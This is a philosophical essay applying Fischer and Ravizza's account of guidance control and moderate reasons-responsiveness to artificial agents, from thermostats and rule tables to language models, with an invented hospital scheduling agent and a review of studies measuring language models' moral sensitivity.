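# Reasons-Responsiveness and Guidance Control in Artificial Agents

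## Two kinds of control, and why machines are tested for the weaker one

A person has guidance control over an action when the action comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds suitably to reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) as an account of the control that moral responsibility requires. They had human beings in mind, but programs now trade shares, drive cars and help diagnose illness, and some philosophers have begun to ask whether anything in the account excludes machines.

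Moral responsibility requires more than causing something. We don't resent a falling branch for denting a car. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, starts from a view that goes back to Peter Strawson, on which to be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of "reactive attitudes" such as gratitude, respect and resentment, and of the praise, blame and punishment that go with them. On one rival view he mentions, responsible agents are those whom moral judgments can properly describe, for example as brave or cowardly. On another, they are those whom others may properly ask to account for what they did. Fischer does not choose among the three, because he thinks his conditions for responsibility fit any of them.

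Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, describe three distinctive features of these reactions. The reactions look back at what someone did rather than forward to improving behaviour, they imply that the person deserves them, and they fundamentally concern the regard for others that the conduct reveals. In their example, an investor loses her savings. If a human broker chose the trades, she blames the broker, and perhaps herself for picking him. If software chose them, she is more likely to blame the programmer. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller allow that this may be correct, but point out that the programmers of a learning system often do not know which rules it follows, which makes them less obvious targets of blame than the programmers of older software.

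Most theorists set at least two conditions on responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The control condition is that the agent had the right sort of control over what they did, and force or coercion can prevent it from being met. The epistemic condition is that the agent knew certain things, such as what they were doing and the moral reasons for or against it. Suppose a doctor checks the chart but still gives a patient the wrong blood because of a rare laboratory mistake. She has full control of her hands, but she is excused because she didn't know the blood was wrong and wasn't at fault for not knowing.

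The distinction between control and awareness is not sharp. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller treat awareness as an aspect of control, since no one can respond to a reason they are unable to notice. Fischer and Ravizza's account also includes a capacity to recognise reasons.

Some work on AI leaves control unexamined. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) formalizes a causal and an epistemic condition for responsibility, but assumes that systems always meet the third condition, control. That is a fair way to divide a hard problem, but control is not safe to assume. One reason, given in *Beyond Personhood* (2024), a paper on language models, is that a system might represent complex moral judgments and still be unable to act on them.

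### The car that could only go right

Fischer's stock example is a driver turning right. He tells it in the first person, but here the driver is called Sally. She wants to turn right, so she signals, turns the wheel and carefully guides the car to the right. The car is working properly, and if she had decided to go left, it would have gone left. Sally has guidance control because she guides the car. She also has the power to guide it somewhere else, which gives her regulative control as well.

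Now put her in a driving-school car with dual controls, a variant from Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*. An instructor sits beside her, ready to take over and send the car to the right if she shows any inclination to go another way. She shows none. She signals and turns exactly as before, and the instructor does nothing. The car was going to go right whatever Sally wanted, so she lacks regulative control. Yet she steers just as she did in the ordinary car, and it would be odd to say that she did not control the turn. (In Fischer's main version there is no instructor, only a hidden fault in the steering that would pull the car right if the driver tried anything else. The point is the same.)

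Guidance control still requires more than causing the car to move. If Sally had sneezed and jerked the wheel, she would have caused a right turn without guiding the car.

Suppose she turned right in order to soak a pedestrian at the kerb. The instructor's presence seems a poor excuse, because he played no part in what she did and she did not know that he would step in. Fischer wants to draw out this intuition, but he concedes that the car cases do not settle the matter, because a driver with faulty steering could at least have decided, or tried, to go left. Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, in which the standby intervener watches the agent's brain, are meant to remove even those alternatives.

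If the intuition holds up, it changes an old argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Many philosophers think that nobody in a deterministic world could ever do otherwise than they do. Fischer's position, semicompatibilism, is that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not those philosophers are right, because responsibility requires guidance control, which depends on how the action actually came about.

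Part of the appeal is that responsibility no longer depends on physics. Fischer does not want our standing as responsible agents to "hang on a thread", so that we would have to give it up if we learned that the basic laws carry probabilities of 100% rather than 99%. He presents this as something a good theory should deliver, not as evidence that his theory is true. He also admits that determinism might undermine responsibility directly, rather than by removing alternatives, perhaps because the real source of the action would lie outside the agent. Fischer finds none of the reasons offered for this view good, but a reader who accepts one of them can grant everything about Sally and still reject semicompatibilism. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer 2006) even describes the case against requiring regulative control as a set of intuitive considerations rather than, strictly speaking,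 an argument.

An agent has guidance control over an action when the action comes from a mechanism that is both moderately reasons-responsive and the agent's own. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean only the way the action came about, such as through ordinary deliberation or habit.

To assess responsiveness, we hold fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated and consider how the agent would have behaved through it if the reasons had been different. Responsiveness involves both receptivity, the capacity to recognise the reasons there are, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on them. Fischer demands more of receptivity than of reactivity, and requires that some of the reasons be moral. Because the mechanism is held fixed, the instructor is irrelevant to the assessment. If Sally had been inclined to go left, the instructor would have made the turn, which is a different mechanism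 from her steering. The assessment depends on whether her own practical reasoning would have registered, say, a child stepping into the road on the right.

Fischer includes the ownership condition because of manipulation. Someone could secretly stimulate a person's brain to produce a process that responds well to reasons, and Fischer denies that the person would be responsible for the results. The process must be the agent's own. On his view, an agent makes it his own by acquiring certain beliefs about himself, including the belief that he is a fair target for others' moral reactions.

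When the question is about an outcome and not only an action, Fischer also requires that a different bodily movement would have led to a different result, leaving aside any standby causes that were never triggered. Sally's turning of the wheel has to pass the test for actions, and the car has to be connected to the wheel. For a machine that outputs text for other software to carry out, the path from output to outcome can be long.

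### Why this test suits machines

Requiring regulative control would introduce a dispute that philosophers have not settled for people; Fischer speaks of "Dialectical Stalemates". Regulative control is also the more demanding standard, because it adds the ability to do otherwise to guidance control. A system that lacks guidance control therefore lacks both, and there is no need to decide whether it could have done otherwise. Showing that a system has guidance control does not settle the dispute, and those who think alternatives are necessary will want evidence that it has them.

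Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reach the same starting point by another route. Libertarians about free will hold that free action requires determinism to be false. As far as Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller know, no one has ever suggested that artificial systems have that kind of free will, so any control machines have is most likely compatibilist, and reasons-responsiveness is the most popular compatibilist account. The capacities it requires could all belong to a wholly material system that obeys natural laws, with no soul or self outside physics. If a person's responsibility does not depend on whether those laws are deterministic, then giving the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same does not by itself disqualify a program.

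Nor does the account demand that every action follow conscious deliberation. Someone who dodges a frisbee without thinking responds to a reason, and so does someone who sees a drowning child and is in the water before any reflection. So a critic cannot dismiss a program merely by pointing out that it never stops to ponder. (The critic can still argue that consciousness matters for some other reason.)

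Testing machines for guidance control also has a practical advantage. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the process that actually produced the action and what that same process would have done in other circumstances. With Sally, we have to imagine those circumstances, but engineers who have a copy of a program can often run it again with one fact changed and record the result. This turns some of the account's "what if" questions into experiments, though it doesn't show which facts are moral reasons or whether the changed run counts as the same mechanism.

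Fischer did not build the account with machines in mind, and he sometimes uses them as a contrast. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* he remarks that we prefer to be creatures who at least sometimes act freely, rather than robots or mere automata. That remark concerns what people value, and he gives no argument there that an artificial system could not satisfy the account's conditions. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller take up that question and see no barrier in principle to a machine meeting the control condition. They expect the trouble to come from the epistemic condition, which requires an agent to be aware of an action as its own. They deliberately avoid discussing particular systems, although these differ a great deal.

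### From a thermostat to a language model

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off. The manufacturer fixed the rule it follows, and the householder can change the setting but not the rule.

A rule-based program has many more rules, all written by people. A bank's program might refuse a loan when the applicant's debts exceed a certain share of income, unless a guarantor has signed, and pass the file to a clerk when a document is missing. With patience, a programmer can trace any decision back to the lines that produced it. The program cannot respond to a circumstance that no rule covers. Without a rule about medical debt, it treats an applicant whose debts come from a sick child's treatment like any other applicant with the same debts.

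People write the learning procedure for a learned system, and that procedure produces the rule the system follows. One large family of these systems learns by reinforcement, that is, from a numerical reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this process as a loop. The agent receives information about its current state and a number for how good that state is. It then selects one of the available actions, which leads to a new state, and the loop begins again. The aim is to collect as much value as possible over the long run. The system's policy is the rule that maps what it receives to what it does.

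In a program that learns to play Atari video games, the policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation that turns the pixels on the screen into a rating for each possible move. The calculation contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. These start out more or less random, so the program plays badly at first. During training, the program plays the game, and after each batch of experience a learning algorithm alters the weights slightly so that moves which tend to raise the score get higher ratings. After many repetitions, the program plays well. If it shelters behind a barrier, it does so because weights that produce sheltering went with higher scores, not because anyone told it to. Engineers commonly stop adjusting the weights once the program plays well, and use them as they are.

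Such a player adapts its moves to circumstances to pursue a goal, which many philosophers regard as the core of control. The encyclopedia entry nonetheless describes praising one for saving the Earth's cities in *Space Invaders* as deeply implausible, and it considers what the player might lack: long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness, or some say over its own aims. Of these, the moral sense connects most directly with Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires that the agent be able to recognise some reasons as moral.

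A language model is also a neural network with weights, usually billions of them. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further, using rewards and examples of good answers, to follow instructions and complete tasks. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the prompt varies. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces its own, such as a company's standing instructions, a user's request, documents and the conversation so far. The same weights can produce a patient tutor or a brusque clerk, depending on the prompt. To generate text, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece. The surrounding software commonly picks one by sampling, a random draw weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

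The model by itself produces only words. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, ordinary software that supplies instructions, memory and tools and turns the model's output into actions. Suppose a shop uses such a system to handle refunds. The scaffold builds a prompt from the shop's policy, the customer's complaint and notes on earlier contacts. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then outputs a command to refund forty pounds. The scaffold sends the command to the payment system or, if the sum is over a limit set by a programmer, holds it for a member of staff. A change to any one of the weights, the shop's instructions, the stored notes, the random draw or the scaffold's limit might change whether the customer gets her money.

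## The test for moderate reasons-responsiveness

In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza distinguish strong, weak and moderate responsiveness to reasons. All three concern the same possible scenarios, in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do something other than what it did. (For AI systems, we assume for now that changing the reasons leaves the mechanism the same.) In any of these scenarios, the agent might fail to recognise the reason, recognise it but choose against it, or choose well but not carry out the choice. Fischer (2021), in *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, the Polish translation of a 1987 paper, separates these failures and attributes the second to some people with compulsions or phobias. Failing to recognise a reason is a failure of receptivity, and failing to choose or act on a recognised reason is a failure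 of reactivity.

The three grades are then:

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, in the scenario most like the actual one, the agent recognises the sufficient reason, chooses to do otherwise and does otherwise.
- It is weakly responsive if there is at least one scenario, however far-fetched, in which the agent recognises the sufficient reason and does otherwise.
- It is moderately responsive if the agent recognises sufficient reasons in a range of scenarios that form an understandable pattern, some of those reasons are moral, and in at least one scenario the agent does otherwise for the reason it recognised.

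The test uses imagined scenarios to reveal a capacity. Cyr and Tognazzini explain in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility* that if a decision process detects reasons across an intelligible range of possible circumstances, we can say that the actual process is able to detect them. The agent need not have had access to any of those circumstances. Similarly, a glass in a padded box is fragile even if nothing can break it while it stays there.

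### Weak will and the ferry killer

Fischer illustrates why strong responsiveness is too much to ask with an evening at a basketball game. He thinks it over in the ordinary way and goes. If there had been a sufficient reason to stay at home, it would have been a manuscript deadline, and he would have gone anyway, knowing that he should be working. His reasoning is therefore not strongly responsive, but nothing went wrong in how he decided, and it would be odd to deny that he was responsible for going. He makes the same point about praise. Someone who gives up an afternoon to work for a charity deserves credit, even if she would have done the same with a deadline approaching.

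The problem is worse for wrongdoing. Suppose Fischer steals a book from a shop, knowing that it is wrong and that he will get caught. There is already a sufficient reason not to steal, so the closest scenario with such a reason is the actual one, in which he steals the book. The same is true of anyone who knowingly acts against a sufficient reason, so if responsibility required strong responsiveness, weakness of will would be a complete excuse. Strong responsiveness requires a close fit between reasons and action, which is a sign of great virtue. Fischer concludes that it is enough for responsibility but not necessary.

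In the 1987 paper he proposed weak responsiveness instead. The basketball fan meets that condition easily, because he would have stayed at home if the ticket had cost a thousand dollars.

Almost anyone can meet the test for weak reasons-responsiveness. Suppose a man who kills passengers on a ferry would stop for only one reason, such as one of them smoking a particular brand of cigar. Neither the passengers' terror nor the prospect of prison matters to him. He still passes as weakly responsive, because in one scenario he would see a reason to stop and act on it. Yet he seems far too disconnected from reasons to be responsible for what he does. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on how the theory applies to autism, gives the milder example of a shoplifter who could hold back only if a teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* at the café next door. Fischer and Ravizza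 call this the "problem of strange patterns". Adding more reasons of the same sort doesn't solve it, because the killer would be no easier to understand if he would also stop for a red umbrella or a man humming.

In their book chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012, online edition) therefore look for a condition between strong and weak responsiveness, and they find it by setting a stricter requirement for receptivity than for reactivity. Some legal theorists also want a middle standard. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) rejects strong responsiveness as too demanding and weak responsiveness because it would hold people responsible who do not deserve blame or punishment. However, it applies the moderate standard to whole agents, not to their mechanisms.

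### An understandable pattern

Prices show most easily why the test requires a pattern. *Remixed Responsibility* (Taylor, 2016) recounts Fischer and Ravizza's case of Brown, who enjoys a non-addictive drug called Plezu that makes him waste hours on the sofa. Brown would not take the drug if it cost $1,000, so he apparently recognises a high price as a sufficient reason to abstain. But he would take it at $2,000 and at $3,000. He therefore does not seem to understand that $1,000 is too high, since anyone who did would see that a higher price is also too high.

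Brown lacks regular receptivity. To have it, an agent must recognise sufficient reasons in a coherent pattern, which includes seeing why some reasons are stronger than others. Fischer and Ravizza suggest testing for this with an imaginary interview. The interviewer asks the agent which considerations would be sufficient reasons in actual and hypothetical situations, and tries to make sense of the answers in light of the agent's own values and beliefs. A miser and a spendthrift can therefore both pass, even though they would stop buying at very different prices.

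The pattern must do more than make sense on the agent's own terms, because a delusion can be orderly. If the ferry killer believed that the passengers were demons and that demons fear cigars, an interviewer who knew this could predict his answers. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the pattern must be "minimally grounded in reality".

They don't require perfection. Everyone overlooks some reasons, and they leave it to judgment how much regularity to demand.

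Weak reactivity requires much less, only that the agent recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it in one possible scenario. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, imagine Marcia, who is depressed and breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. She knew she had sufficient reason to go, and she knows she has been letting her other friends down in the same way, so her recognition of reasons follows a pattern. Coates and Swenson think a fire would have got her out of the flat, as would a credible offer of a million dollars for going out for an hour. That is enough for weak reactivity, provided that the same depressed reasoning that kept her at home would have led her to leave.

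Recognising one reason is poor evidence that an agent can recognise another, as Brown's case shows, so we need a pattern of recognition before we can credit the agent with the power to recognise the reason it actually faced. Fischer and Ravizza think the power to act is different because "reactivity is all of a piece": a mechanism that can turn one recognised reason into action can do so with any other. On this view, a single success shows that the shoplifter had the power to act on what he knew, and his failure to use it is no excuse. Critics dispute the claim, but Fischer and Ravizza stand by it in *Replies* (2000).

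This difference in treatment means that an agent could pass the test and still be unable to recognise the one reason that mattered, because receptivity does not have to be complete. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) gives an example. Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, not yours. The test seems to give the wrong result whether or not this pattern of recognition counts as understandable. If it does, Tony is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen the reason against it. If it doesn't, he isn't responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, either, although he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

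One could reply that Tony is impossible, because anyone who can see one person's pain as a reason can see another's as one too. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing, but they point out that the case works just as well with someone who recognises every type of reason except pain. They suggest also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the sufficient reason actually present. This seems to be the right repair, because the pattern is supposed to be evidence of that ability, and Tony's case shows that the evidence can mislead.

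### Children, animals and psychopaths

Taylor takes the clause about moral reasons to explain why we do not always hold children morally responsible, even though they respond to some reasons. A small child may leave the stove alone because it is hot, or put down a toy in exchange for a biscuit. Children presumably come to recognize moral reasons gradually. Coates and Swenson think that young adolescents are less responsible than adults because they are less receptive to reasons, and they argue that responsibility comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza instead treat responsibility as a threshold and allow degrees only in blameworthiness.

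A dog that leaves the roast alone while its owner is in the room is responding to the owner's presence. But if it cannot recognise any moral reason, such as that the roast belongs to someone else, its mechanism is not moderately reasons-responsive. Taylor writes that animals have a minimal form of guidance control, but that can only mean that they steer their movements, as Sally steers her car, and not that they have guidance control as Fischer and Ravizza define it.

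Whether a psychopath passes the test depends on what he can recognise as a reason. If he recognises no moral considerations as reasons, including other people's pain, he fails the moral clause and is not responsible, however cleverly he looks after his own interests. If he recognises his victim's pain as a reason not to hurt her but cares more about his own amusement, he can pass. As Todd and Tognazzini state the test, the reason he reacts to need not be a moral one, so it would be enough that he would let her go if he saw a police car. Which description fits actual psychopaths is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what recognising a moral reason involves. A person can know that everybody calls an act wrong without seeing this as any reason not to do it.

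### An AI agent that books appointments

In an invented example, a hospital's AI agent must fill clinic appointments in the order in which patients booked them. According to her file, one patient near the end of the queue has a 50% chance of permanent harm if she waits her turn. The agent records in its working notes that this danger is a reason to see her sooner, but then fills the appointments in booking order anyway.

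The engineers run the agent on ten variants of the case in which only the risk differs, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They turn off random sampling, so each variant has a single result. Assume that even a 10% risk of permanent harm outweighs the booking order, so all ten variants contain a sufficient reason to change it. Assume also that the working notes reliably indicate what the agent recognises (a large assumption for a real system). The agent recognises the danger in the eight variants with a risk of 30% or more, but it changes the order only at 100%.

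The agent is not strongly responsive, because it kept to the booking order even though the original case already contained a sufficient reason to do otherwise. It would also fail the stricter reading that *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* adopts, which requires the agent to do otherwise in every scenario that contains a sufficient reason. This agent did so in one of ten. If strong responsiveness were necessary for responsibility, the agent's failure to act on a danger it had recognised would be its excuse, as in the shoplifter's case.

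The 100% variant is enough to make the agent weakly responsive. But weak responsiveness is a very low standard, since an agent that recognised the danger only in that variant would also meet it.

Moderate responsiveness depends less on how many variants the agent recognises as dangerous than on which ones. This agent overlooks the two smallest risks and recognises every larger one. It tolerates more risk than it should, but an interviewer could easily follow its pattern. A second agent that also recognises the danger in eight variants, but misses it at 70% and 80%, is in Brown's position. Unless something explains the two misses, such as those notes arriving as scans it could not read, the second agent is not regularly receptive.

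The first agent also satisfies the remaining clauses. A patient's danger is a moral reason, and in one variant the agent changed the order of the queue. This counts only if the agent moved the patient because of the danger, and not because the software happened to treat "100%" as an instruction to reorder the queue. If so, the agent is moderately reasons-responsive. And if reacting to one reason to do otherwise shows that an agent can react to any such reason, this agent could also have acted on the 50% risk.

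An interviewer might reasonably object that passing these ten variants should not carry much weight, because they all concern one reason. They don't show whether the agent would recognise that another patient's greater danger should come first, or that a note is two years out of date. A pattern of reasons-recognition is supposed to include how reasons fit together, and the engineers would have to vary several reasons at once to test that.

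It also matters where the original case falls in the agent's pattern. If the note had put the risk at 20%, the overall pattern would be the same and the agent would still count as regularly receptive, but it would have overlooked the reason it actually faced. Its situation would be close to Tony's, except that Tony is unable to see the reason in any scenario, and one failed run does not show that the agent is unable to. It might have recognised a 20% risk if the note had specified the harm. Under Todd and Tognazzini's additional requirement, the engineers would have to check this before drawing any conclusion.

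The example also fits Coates and Swenson's proposal that how reactive an agent is depends on how far we have to depart from the actual case before it acts on a sufficient reason. This agent kept a patient waiting when the risk of harm was 50% and would have moved her only if harm was certain. An agent that would have moved her at 60% is more reactive and, other things being equal, more responsible for leaving her waiting at 50%.

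### A thermostat and a rule table

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on in a room at 17. If the room had been at 25, there would have been sufficient reason to leave the heating off, and the thermostat would have left it off. Fischer's 1987 definition of weak responsiveness requires only that there be some scenario in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the actual mechanism operates and the agent does otherwise. Read literally, this definition includes the thermostat. The 1998 definition also requires the agent to recognise the reason. The thermostat fails this requirement because its sensor opens or closes a circuit, but nothing in it treats warmth as counting against more heating.

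If we count registering a temperature as a primitive kind of recognition, the thermostat does well on most of the test. Its pattern is orderly, because if it registers 22 degrees as too warm it also registers 23 as too warm, and it reacts every time. But it fails the moral clause. If the boiler were leaking carbon monoxide into a room where someone was asleep, the thermostat would still switch the heating on at 17 degrees, however great the danger to the sleeper.

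A fixed rule table fails a different clause, the requirement of a pattern. Suppose the hospital replaces its agent with a table of two rules: if a note contains the code RED, move the patient to the front, and otherwise keep the booking order. None of the ten variants contains the code, so the table keeps the booking order in all of them, even when harm is certain. On a strict view, the table recognises nothing, because it only matches letters and would move a patient forward if her note read "not code RED". Only the person who wrote the rule recognised the reason. If we are generous again and count a match as recognising the danger, the table registers a moral reason and acts on it, so it is weakly responsive. But it registers a danger marked RED and misses a certain and permanent harm described in plain figures, which is no more understandable than refusing a drug at $1,000 and buying it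 at $2,000.

A better table could hide this failure. Three rules would reproduce the AI agent's results: below 30%, do nothing special; from 30% to 99%, print that the danger is a reason and keep the order; at 100%, print the same line and move the patient. The engineers could not tell the two systems apart on the ten variants. They would have to write a new note, such as a warning that the patient could lose her sight by Friday, and see whether the agent recognises a danger that the table's rules don't cover. Someone could then add a rule for eyesight. For any finite list of variants there is a table that gives the right answers, so whether a system recognises reasons can't depend only on its score on such a list.

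## Whether a trained policy can recognise moral reasons

A rule table can reproduce the right answers on any finite list of cases, so a system that recognises reasons must have something inside it that the table lacks. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think such a system needs surprisingly little. They imagine a sceptic who says machines cannot notice moral facts because they have no detectors for them, and reply that people seem to have none either. We have specific visual detectors only for basic properties such as shade and colour, yet we see apples. Similarly, we notice that a swimmer needs help by noticing that she is yelling and moving her arms, which a machine can also detect.

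On their account, a system detects a condition S when it has a distinctive internal state R that correlates with S, meaning that P(S|R) ≠ P(S). Suppose a network processes video clips of a beach, and one clip in a thousand shows a swimmer in trouble. Of the clips that put the network into a certain state, one in five shows a swimmer in trouble. The state raises the probability of trouble from 0.001 to 0.2, so the network detects swimmers in trouble, even if its engineers have never noticed the state.

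This refutes the sceptic's argument, but the condition is very easy to meet. The state may be tracking the lifeguard, who leaves his chair in most of the clips where someone is in trouble. It would then correlate with people being in trouble on that beach, but it would never occur on a beach without a lifeguard, however many people were drowning. Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity covers a range of possible circumstances, and a correlation that depends on the lifeguard would not hold across them.

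Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller themselves raise another objection, that a system might detect everything we detect and still not become aware of any of it as a reason to act. For example, it could register a drowning swimmer much as it registers a gull. They answer that the relevant kind of awareness is having information available for inference and for guiding behaviour, and that a machine can have this. They say a system needs only a function to represent the moral standing of an action. The function takes actions and circumstances and returns a value such as "permissible" or "wrong", and feedback can adjust it.

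That answer assumes too much. Such a function returns verdicts, but so did the hospital's two-rule table. Recognising a patient's danger as a reason means treating it as counting in favour of seeing her sooner, so that greater danger counts for more and something else could outweigh it. The answer works if a system's function has this structure, but someone has to show that for each system, because returning verdicts is no evidence of it.

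### Recognising a reason without feeling it

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) distinguishes more carefully between detecting a moral feature and recognising a reason. Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would hurt nobody. If he is sensitive to moral considerations, he notices that the injury matters morally. If he also recognises moral reasons, he counts the injury against taking the short path. Someone else might recognise moral reasons but have little of this sensitivity. He knows that causing pain is a reason not to do something, but he reads faces badly and often doesn't notice when a person is in pain. Semler's account of responsiveness also includes the ability to change one's decisions in light of these reasons, which is close to reactivity.

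She argues that none of this requires phenomenal consciousness, the kind a creature has if there is something it is like to be it. People often notice suffering by feeling something themselves, but they can also learn of it from a written description, or from knowing what happens in a brain in pain. The agent has to get the information, but it doesn't matter how. To recognise the information as a reason, the agent then only has to treat it as one when evaluating its options.

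The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a responsive agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that this confuses what is usual in people with what is necessary. We sometimes decide by following an argument while feeling nothing in particular, or against our feelings. If we discovered that someone had made a long series of flexible and apt moral decisions uninfluenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

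Véliz could answer that the people in these examples have all felt pain at some time, and that this experience lets them understand why pain matters. Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is therefore partly speculative. She offers her argument as a way to shift the burden of proof. Shifting it is probably enough for receptivity, since Fischer and Ravizza define receptivity without mentioning feelings, and anyone who wants to add them needs to give a reason.

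Semler (2025) is much more sceptical about existing systems. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. People rank possible answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler compares the resulting chatbot to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He has recognised a reason, but not a moral one. She thinks all of a chatbot's reasons have this form; it would have given sexist answers if the raters had preferred them.

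The last claim is surely true, but it concerns how the chatbot came to be as it is. A child whose parents praised cruelty might have grown up cruel, and we don't infer that a kind adult is only after praise. Semler anticipates this comparison and replies that children, unlike these systems, come to reflect critically on moral principles. That is a fair point about understanding, but receptivity is a narrower matter. Once training is over, no rater is watching most conversations, and receptivity depends on which features of a case the chatbot's judgement follows. Features that please raters and features that matter morally usually occur together, like the drowning swimmer and the lifeguard, so finding out which ones the judgement follows requires cases where only one kind is present.

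### Measuring receptivity

The hospital's engineers could do this by editing patients' files. Some edits would change only details that are morally irrelevant to a patient's place in the queue, such as a surname, the order of the paragraphs or the brand of scanner. Others would change something relevant, such as the risk of harm, whether the harm would be permanent, or whether another clinic has already treated the patient. The engineers would also rerun the unedited files, because a model that uses sampling can give different answers for the same file.

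Suppose a test starts with 200 files. On a simple rerun, the agent's judgement about who should come first changes in 10 of them, or 5%. It changes in 14, or 7%, after an irrelevant edit, and in 130, or 65%, after a relevant edit large enough to matter. Irrelevant details therefore have little effect, since 7% is close to the rerun rate, while the much higher 65% shows that the agent is picking up something that matters. Both comparisons are needed, because a program that always answers "keep the booking order" would also be stable under irrelevant edits, and one that reacts to every edit would also catch the relevant ones.

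Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern applies to particular cases, so it matters which 70 relevant edits had no effect. If they mostly involve modest changes in risk, the agent is a little too cautious about changing the queue, and an interviewer could follow its pattern. If they mostly involve patients whose relatives wrote the notes, the agent tends to overlook relevant changes for those patients, and the 65% figure does not show this.

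The method also needs someone to decide in advance which details are relevant. With scanner brands this is easy.

### What the tests have found

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Most of these evaluations were poorly suited to measuring receptivity. In 52 papers, researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers. Only 28 checked whether the judgements stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions, and 23 looked at how models weigh morally relevant features. Nearly all used tidy cases that made the relevant facts conspicuous, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and then evaluating it on the last 1%. A real hospital file may run to thirty pages, with nothing to mark the sentence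 about the patient's eyesight. Snoswell and colleagues counted only one paper that made models extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six language models twelve short moral cases from earlier research. The models had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement, and identify any further information needed. Members of the public answered the same questions, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. The researchers then repeated the exercise with twelve unpublished cases, which mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language.

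On the familiar cases, four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying what mattered. On the new cases, none did better and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell furthest, with scores implying that a judge would prefer its list to the human one about 53% of the time on the familiar cases and 41% on the new ones. Once they had a list of features, though, the models gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

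So the weakness seems to lie in noticing, where receptivity begins. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, because the two sets of cases also had different stories. The models may also have seen the older cases in training, which would have improved their results in the first experiment. For each case, Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers but each model's first answer. Professional philosophers, who were added in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Either expertise doesn't help with such cases or the judges couldn't see the difference it made.

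Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, avoided the problem of different stories by comparing each case with a noisy version of itself. They had GPT-5.4 generate moral cases, kept 1,000, and tested eight models. The noise was a short emotional or neutral story placed before the case, irrelevant details added to it, or an unrelated chat history. Each model listed the morally relevant features with and without the noise, and a program scored how close the two lists were in meaning. Noise often changed the number of features, but for all eight models the similarity in meaning stayed above the researchers' threshold. They conclude that models are more morally sensitive than recent work, including their own, suggested.

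This is a better design with newer models, and it should count for more than the 2025 result. But it measures only stability under irrelevant changes, so a model that listed harm, fairness and honesty for every case would get an excellent score. Kilov and colleagues guard against this by citing earlier comparisons with people, which indicate that models do well on clean cases. The similarity score can also miss important omissions, because two lists can be close in meaning overall even if one lacks the single feature that should have decided the case. The changes in length might only reflect how finely a model divides its points, as the researchers suspect, but an omission would also change the length.

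In both experiments, the models listed moral features because someone had asked them to. Semler thinks responsiveness requires noticing such features without being asked. If a user wants code for hacking a website, for example, a sensitive system would register the moral problem while working on the code. She grants that chatbots sometimes do this.

Judgements are less stable than lists of features. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) chose among five verdicts on who was at fault. Another model then edited the stories. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited versions, and both found that every one preserved the central conflict.

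Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about as low as one could hope for, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed even when nothing was edited. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person but without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. One could defend some of those changes, because a sensible reader may trust a narrator's account of her own quarrel less than a neutral report. The effects of the question's format are harder to defend, because the format has no bearing on who was at fault. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether a model explained itself before giving its verdict, or where the instructions appeared in the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

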